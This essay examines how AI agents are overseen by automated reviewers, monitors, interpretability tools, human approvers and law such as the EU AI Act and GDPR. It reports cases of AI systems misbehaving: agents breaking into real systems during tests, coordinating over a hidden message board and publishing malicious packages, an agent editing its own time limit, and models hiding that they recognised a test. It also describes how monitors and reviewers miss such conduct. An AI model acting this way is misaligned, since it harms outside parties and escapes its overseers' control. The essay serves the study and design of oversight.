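A reviewer adds little if it has the same blind spots as the agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that software at OpenAI reviews every code change staff propose, and that the reviewer is part of the same model as the agent that writes much of the code. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, which suggests the comments are useful, but developers can't react to faults the reviewer didn't mention.

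Anthropic's results hint that the agent and its reviewer share faults. An agent that overwrites a project's history because the user asked for a clean-up has read too much into the request, and a reviewer that allows the action has usually made the same mistake. Shared faults would also explain why the reviewer did worst on the real cases. A Claude model had already treated those actions as sensible, while the synthetic cases included many actions that a Claude model might never have tried. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

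Both companies try to keep the reviewer's judgement separate from the agent's. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval step as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic shows its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands but leaves out the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving an action. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the reviewer did worse on the 52 cases.

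These measures should help with excuses, but they can't help when both models misunderstand the user's own words in the same way. To find out how common that is, researchers could test reviewers based on different companies' models on the same real cases and count the cases that every reviewer misses.

### Monitors that raise an alarm

Auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent can prevent harm because the agent waits for their verdict. Other monitors read what agents have done or are doing and alert someone, so preventing harm depends on the response to the alert. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of such monitors for the company's internal agents. Probes read a model's internal activity, then a model reviews the agent's work, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and finally people respond. The last step can fail even when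 the earlier ones work, as it did when OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue.

Software can also audit old records on a scale that people can't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after finding that its models had broken into real systems during tests. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need more than 70 years of full-time work. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

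An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four. Anthropic had used an AI agent to identify sessions that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked some of them. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Even a reviewer that caught every problem in the transcripts it read would not have helped, because it would never have received these.

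Many monitors rely on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and that reasoning may become less informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

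Researchers are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity directly. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe these numbers in words and a second copy to reconstruct them from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

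The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true as a reader would understand it. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Investigators seem to have made little use of such tools so far. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's and OpenAI's reports on the July attack and found no mention of interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

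### Who oversees the reviewer

Vendors set default rules for what the reviewer should stop, and customers can change some of them. Anthropic supplies more than 20 default rules for blocking actions, and by default its reviewer trusts only the code repository the user is working in. Users can add other trusted places and exceptions. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's default policy, lets companies replace part of it, and gives a company's rules priority over an individual user's. These settings matter as much as the model, because each exception reduces false alarms but may let more dangerous actions through. If the reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox so that safe work doesn't need review, instead of setting the reviewer to approve more.

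A company's rules also cover only its own side of a transaction. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that checks written by the organisation that runs an agent can limit what the agent can access, but don't establish its legal authority to act. For example, a reviewer may correctly find that a purchase is within the buyer's limits, but the seller still can't tell whether anyone authorised the agent to make it.

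Random checks can easily miss a reviewer's mistakes when dangerous actions are rare. In the example with 100 dangerous actions, the reviewer lets 17 through, along with about 99,500 harmless ones. An auditor who read 1,000 of these approved actions at random would have only a 16% chance of finding even one of the 17. Planting known dangerous actions works better because the auditor knows how many the reviewer should catch, although planted cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

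monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, want outsiders to do this testing from within AI companies. They note that monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. The evaluators would check whether the monitors cover every place where agents run, whether they would detect an agent that escaped control, and whether anyone has good reason to trust them. The proposal comes from Apollo Research, which would benefit from more work of this kind. But the need for outside testing doesn't rest only on its word. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

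The companies that make these reviewers don't recommend relying on them for everything. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic says that replacing careful manual approval of every action with auto mode is "arguably a regression", and advises people to review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

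This advice is compatible with the poor performance of Anthropic's testers, because people with fewer decisions to make can spend longer on each. If 200 of the 100,000 actions could affect a live system, a person could spend ten minutes on each and finish in about 33 hours. Reviewing all 100,000 that way would take eight years of full-time work.

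## Proposals for where a human must decide

If automated reviewers check most of what agents do, a person can spend ten minutes on each of the 200 riskiest actions, but someone must first decide which actions those are. Governments, researchers and companies have proposed several criteria. The choice of criteria affects both how many decisions people make and what they need to make them, because preventing a loss requires different information and powers from hearing a complaint.

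### Actions that nobody can undo

Many proposals, including Singapore's framework for agentic AI, would have a human decide on irreversible actions. Guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also singles out irreversible actions such as deleting data, according to *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

This criterion would leave people with few decisions. In Anthropic's records, only about one tool call in 125 seemed irreversible. But people often judge such actions badly from an approval prompt. The company's paid testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

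Better design can also make many of these actions reversible. The agent that deleted 700 gigabytes of Sebastien Guillemot's data did lasting harm only if no copy existed. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping the deleted data for 30 days would have cost $14. A person would then have a month to notice that something is missing, rather than having to spot the mistake at an approval prompt before it happens.

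Human approval is therefore most useful for actions that restoring a saved copy cannot undo, such as paying a stranger or sending out a confidential file. A delay can also help with some of these. If the system holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, the sender has time to cancel one. But a delay doesn't suit an agent that has to act quickly, such as one bidding in an auction.

### The limits of stopping and undoing

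An emergency kill switch shuts a system down when a particular event occurs. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that someone has to anticipate and specify that event, which is often impossible when agents work in new situations.

This objection is weaker when the trigger is an effect instead of a cause. Someone who didn't foresee the mishandled Windows junctions could still have written a rule that stops an agent after it has deleted 1,000 files. That rule would have saved about 47,000 of the 48,000 files in that incident, but it wouldn't stop an agent from sending a single message that contains a password. A manual stop button doesn't require a predefined trigger, but it only helps if a person notices the problem in time.

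Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving money between two accounts, and someone stops it after it has withdrawn the money from the first but before it has deposited it in the second. Databases avoid this by treating both steps as one transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. When the accounts belong to two companies, this works only if both have agreed beforehand.

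A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, so it works only if such a state exists and people know which one it is. Knight Capital's staff tried something like a rollback when they removed the new software from seven servers, which made the losses worse. Restoring a company's files doesn't retract a message that another company's agent has already acted on.

An agent's owner may be bound by what it did even after it stops. Blycha and colleagues explain that, under common law, a person who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with that agent in good faith and hasn't heard that its authority has ended. They cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879 in which a man remained bound to a trader who had no notice that the man's insanity had ended his agent's authority. An AI agent may deal with thousands of traders before any of them receives notice.

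### Severe harm

Mitchell and colleagues recommend "action gating", which requires explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential action. A company might require a manager's approval for any purchase order of €50,000 or more. But an agent could place nine orders of €6,000 and spend €54,000 without needing approval. This could happen without any attempt to evade the rule, for example if several suppliers each had part of what the agent needed.

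A limit on total spending closes this gap, and Blycha and colleagues propose such limits for groups of agents as well as for each agent. Software should enforce the limit, because a person watching the total may notice too late, as Knight's staff did.

Severe harm is also rare, which makes it hard for people to catch. A manager may approve 300 legitimate orders before a fraudulent one arrives. Deciding in advance how much the company can afford to lose is easier, because the manager rarely has to make that decision and has time to think about it. The manager can then review the few orders that exceed the limit, each accompanied by the kind of clear statement of consequences that helped reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

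### People's rights

*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a recruitment agent that reads applications, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejections. Because the employer can reverse a wrongful rejection and loses little if it doesn't, a rule that requires human review of irreversible or costly actions might let the agent reject people on its own, even though an applicant may lose a year's income.

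Accuracy is a weak reason for keeping a person in this process. In the European Commission's experiment, recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. People can also introduce their own biases when they override an AI.

A better reason to involve a person is that the applicant can tell them something the system didn't know, such as that a two-year gap in employment was spent caring for a parent. This favours letting applicants appeal to someone who can investigate, rather than having a recruiter sign every rejection. But applicants who don't suspect a mistake won't appeal, so the employer also needs to check its rejections for patterns across groups.

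### Unclear instructions and conflicting values

Bolling (2026) proposes in *When the machine should stop and call a human* that people keep decisions about relationships, such as which customer needs a phone call instead of another automated email. Bolling runs a company that sells technology for managing investor relationships, which may explain the example, but companies do face such decisions. There may be no record of what the customer would prefer, and the company may have to weigh kindness against cost.

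Blycha and colleagues discuss a harder case from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, in which an agent runs an online business profitably but by dubious means. The agent could mislead customers about prices while staying under a spending ceiling and dealing only with approved partners. The company would also need a standard such as "do not mislead customers", and software or people to judge whether a message breaks it.

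People are well placed to make such decisions because they are the authority on what they want. Claude Code users also reject far more plans than single prompts. But somebody must notice that a decision is needed. The booking agent that bought a business-class ticket from the wrong airport didn't ask, because its assumptions were usually right. Most failures of Anthropic's automated reviewer were similar, in that it misjudged what the user had agreed to.

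Requiring an agent to list its assumptions before it starts would help users catch mistakes early. For example, a traveller could quickly correct "departing from head office" before the agent books a trip. The list has to be short, though, because checking a long one would take away much of the benefit of delegating.

### Agents' own goals and permissions

In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out research from idea to written paper. Passi and Singh recount that when its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The edit was small and easy to reverse. But an agent that can change its own limits can also remove a spending ceiling or an approval step, so this criterion protects all the other criteria.

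Blycha and colleagues propose letting software that learns from a manager's past decisions narrow an agent's authority, but allowing only a person to widen it. They would also bar an agent from approving requests from agents it created.

Permission decisions suit people because they are few and seldom urgent, but people often make them carelessly. A Claude Code user who clicks "don't ask again" in the middle of a task is probably thinking about the task, not about what the agent might do next month. If the permission expired when the task ended, a careless click would do less damage.

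### What EU law requires

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system requires human oversight depends mainly on its purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classes a recruitment agent as high-risk but lists no such classification for an ordinary coding agent, even though a coding agent may be able to erase a company's database. Article 14, the Act's main provision on human oversight, would therefore not cover many of the accidents with files and databases that have made people worry about agents.

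Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems used as safety components of products such as medical devices.

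The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (whoever develops the system or has it developed) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and each becomes harder when one agent passes work to others.

| What overseers must be able to do | Difficulty with a chain of agents |
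|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Its behaviour depends on other agents, which their owners may change without notice |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Several agents that repeat one assumption can look like independent agreement |
| Interpret the output correctly | The final output may leave out assumptions that earlier agents made |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Other agents may already have acted on it |
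| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The agents to which it passed work may carry on |

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these requirements assume too much about whether people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and whether its actions can technically be halted or reversed. They also find a gap between the duties of the provider and those of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must assign competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it when serious risks arise. But the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to put the provider's measures into practice. For example, an employer could buy a recruitment agent with a well-designed review screen but not give staff time to use it.

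*AI Agents Under EU Law* takes an even stricter view, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes during use in ways that nobody can trace. On this reading, the provider may not sell the agent for that high-risk use, however many people supervise it.

A special rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people, or if the second person sees the first one's answer. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in these settings can lead to someone's arrest.

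Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, whether or not the AI is high-risk. An organisation may make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary or a specific law allows them, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI*. Where the basis is consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

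Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* notes that Article 22 applies only when a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, not whenever an agent is used. That can be hard to tell when several agents work in sequence. Suppose one agent scores 500 applicants, another shortlists 20, and a recruiter interviews those 20. The recruiter decides who gets the job, but no person has considered the other 480. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to the shortlist. According to Freshfields' summary, the AEPD likewise warns that organisations must assess effects that reach people indirectly or through later steps.

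Having the recruiter approve the 480 rejections wouldn't necessarily help. If the recruiter spent an hour on them, each applicant would get seven and a half seconds, and a reviewer who has no real chance to change a decision adds little to the automated process.

It may also be unclear who must answer an applicant's complaint. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports the AEPD's view that responsibility stays with the organisation that deploys the agent and determines its purposes. But the law firm Pearl Cohen notes that when several agents work together, the organisations' legal roles may be unclear or may shift during processing. The applicant may not know that a second company's agent was involved.

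### Voluntary frameworks in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but it suits agents better than the AI Act in one respect, because whether an agent needs human approval depends on what it is about to do as well as the field it works in. Under the framework, a coding agent would need approval before deleting a live database.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which supports voluntary, industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. Better ways to identify agents could help a company find out whose agent is making a request and whom to contact when it misbehaves, but they wouldn't determine which requests need a person's approval.

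### Four designs for oversight

One way to improve oversight is to ask for fewer, better-placed approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which an agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. An agent that reorganises a folder would present one list of 200 changes instead of 200 prompts. The reviewer can see how the changes fit together, much as they can when reviewing a plan.

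Batch review is safe only if the changes haven't taken effect yet or someone can still reverse them. A reviewer could also miss a deletion far down a long list, so the software should put deletions and other unusual changes at the top. In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of prompts didn't by itself make people more careful, which suggests that what reviewers see in a batch matters more than how often they review one.

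Mitchell and colleagues also want to protect the reviewer's attention and skill. Some of their measures make reviewers think before they approve, such as recording their own opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answering a question like what evidence would change their mind. Recording an opinion first suits a hiring decision, where the reviewer can read the application independently, but not a shell command, because the reviewer can't form an opinion about a command before seeing it.

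Other measures track how well people review. A company could plant known errors and give anyone who misses one a break, different work or more training. It could also check whether reviewers take longer over complicated actions and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. Planted errors are more reliable, because staff who are rewarded for long reviews can simply wait before clicking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance.

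Their proposals for the workplace include breaks, shifts, and an end to productivity targets that discourage careful review. They also propose that nobody who benefits from an action going ahead should review it. This removes a reason to approve too easily, but it may also exclude the person who knows the system best. For example, a database administrator may want a change finished by Friday and also be the only person who knows there is no backup. For such changes, the administrator could explain the risks and someone else could decide.

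Rest and good incentives can't supply missing knowledge. Programmers failed to fix a hidden defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they never produced evidence that could have revealed it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend training people in what kinds of error to expect, which seems more likely to help.

Passi and Singh object to treating the user as the main safety mechanism, and they divide responsibility for making oversight possible between the companies that build agents and those that deploy them. Builders would let a user click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. They would also adapt the display to the user, with detailed logs for an expert on a high-stakes task and alerts or summaries for a novice. Deployers would settle in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a second run, and would give those people time and training. Before adopting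 an agent, they would also secure access to its records after an incident and the right to an independent assessment.

This design could prevent failures that better prompts can't, such as those at OpenAI and Knight, where staff had no clear rule on when to stop the system. But a small firm may lack the bargaining power to demand records from a large AI company. Legislators could solve this by making access a legal right.

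Blycha and colleagues propose building legal limits into the software. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry links each agent to the person or company responsible for it. The agent's contracts and policies exist in two matching versions, one in ordinary legal language and one that a computer can apply. Before an agent takes an action that these documents cover, software called a legal interlock checks the action against them and then allows it, denies it, forwards it or escalates it to the responsible person.

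Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to €5,000 per order with approved suppliers, and wants to review any order from a new supplier. The interlock allows a €3,000 order from an approved supplier, denies one for €8,000, and escalates any order from a new supplier. The seller's software can check the agent's authority before accepting the order. Blycha and colleagues compare the responsible person to an investor who takes time to choose the prices at which to buy and sell shares, then leaves software to make the trades at market speed.

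AULA also limits the number of escalations. If agents send too many, the software narrows what they may do or requires a second approver. Narrowing their scope gives the reviewer fewer requests to check but leaves some legitimate work undone.

If the company withdraws the agent's authority, the system cancels the agent's credentials and those of any agents it created. A seller that hasn't been told of the cancellation may still accept the old credentials until they expire, so using credentials that last an hour limits this risk to an hour.

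The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. A contract can't restrict something its drafter forgot, and the system can't make a person consider an escalated request carefully. Someone could run an unregistered agent on private hardware, and AULA could only tell registered companies not to deal with it. The benefits therefore depend on how many companies join. The paper's estimate of the effect on unlawful acts still needs simulations, and AULA is a detailed proposal with no evidence from use.

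### Proposals to slow or limit the agents

All these designs try to make supervision work for whatever agents companies deploy. Other proposals would limit the agents instead. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that "large swarms of agents should be outlawed". Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that the potential for mischief rises with their number. Davenport's main evidence is a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, including attacks on Hugging Face and on RubyGems, a site for sharing software.

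A limit of about ten agents is close to some estimates from research on robots and drones, but those estimates depend on how often each machine needs attention. Ten agents that each ask for approval every four minutes would overwhelm one reviewer, but the same person might easily manage 50 that ask once a day. One researcher was able to supervise dozens of agents as they proved Fermat's Last Theorem because software could check the proof. A ban would also have ruled out the roughly 10,000 agents that, as Davenport notes, OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

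A swarm would also be difficult to define. OpenAI meant the 1,200 agents in the July incident to work separately, so a law against teams of more than ten would have allowed that evaluation. A law against running more than ten agents at once would have covered it, but would also forbid a bank from using 1,200 agents to answer 1,200 customers.

A rule about communication would address the problem more directly. It could require a company to know every channel through which its agents can affect one another, and to stop the agents if they open a new one. Bariach and Law (2026) similarly argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that safety will depend on the world agents share as well as on how well each model behaves.

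Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow the development of new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He also proposes outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training, but not a general pause. People would have to decide whether one generation of models may help build the next, which in effect applies the criterion about agents' own goals and permissions to whole generations.

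The wait would help only if people used it to look for problems. In the July incident, 68 days passed between the first known message from one agent to others and the day OpenAI began to stop the evaluations. A 60-day wait could have ended before the company understood what its agents were doing. With outside evaluators and good monitoring, 60 days might be enough.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's broader call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

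Few governments would say they oppose human control, so the value of an agreement on it depends largely on how the term is defined. A useful agreement would specify which decisions need a person, how quickly people must be able to intervene, and how a government would show that they can.

### Cost, competition and nominal compliance

An obvious objection to all these proposals is the burden of close oversight. That objection is strong against requiring human approval for every action, but weaker against a rule that covers one action in 125.

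A company's own costs also leave out the harm to outsiders, who may bear much of it. According to Bolling, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems with more than 2,000 malicious packages. The people who ran and used that site had no say in how closely OpenAI supervised its tests. Companies would have more reason to spend money on oversight if they had to pay for such damage. Courts may soon clarify how much they owe. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

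Competition is a more serious objection to slowing down, because a company that waits alone gives up some of its lead and may delay dangerous capabilities only slightly. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

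The usual reply is that the same rules should bind everyone. The EU has some power to do this, because its AI Act covers companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems' outputs people use there. But Blycha and colleagues report that the United States has ruled out mandatory licensing or advance clearance for new models, and several leading developers are American. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That risk is a reason to involve outsiders in writing the rules, but it doesn't show that waiting between models is a bad idea.

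Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown AI to be that reliable and that people's needs can conflict. The strength of this reply depends on what the person is there to do. A very reliable agent would need less supervision when it deletes files. But if two owners of a shared folder want incompatible things, even a perfect agent can't satisfy both, and somebody has to settle the disagreement or decide who may settle it.

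Finally, an organisation can comply in name only by assigning someone to approve an agent's actions without giving that person the time, knowledge or authority to refuse. AULA would record each approval against a named person, and Blycha and colleagues see a benefit in making careless approvals traceable. Traceability may encourage care, but it also makes it easier to blame a reviewer who had, say, 400 requests to answer that day.

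A regulator could make this harder by asking for results as well as names. It could ask companies to report, for example, how many planted dangers their reviewers stopped, how many harmless actions they refused, and how many requests each reviewer handled per hour. Companies might plant dangers that are easy to spot, so someone outside the company should choose them. If reviewers stopped only about 14 of 100, as Anthropic's testers did, the company could hardly claim that their approval made those actions safe.
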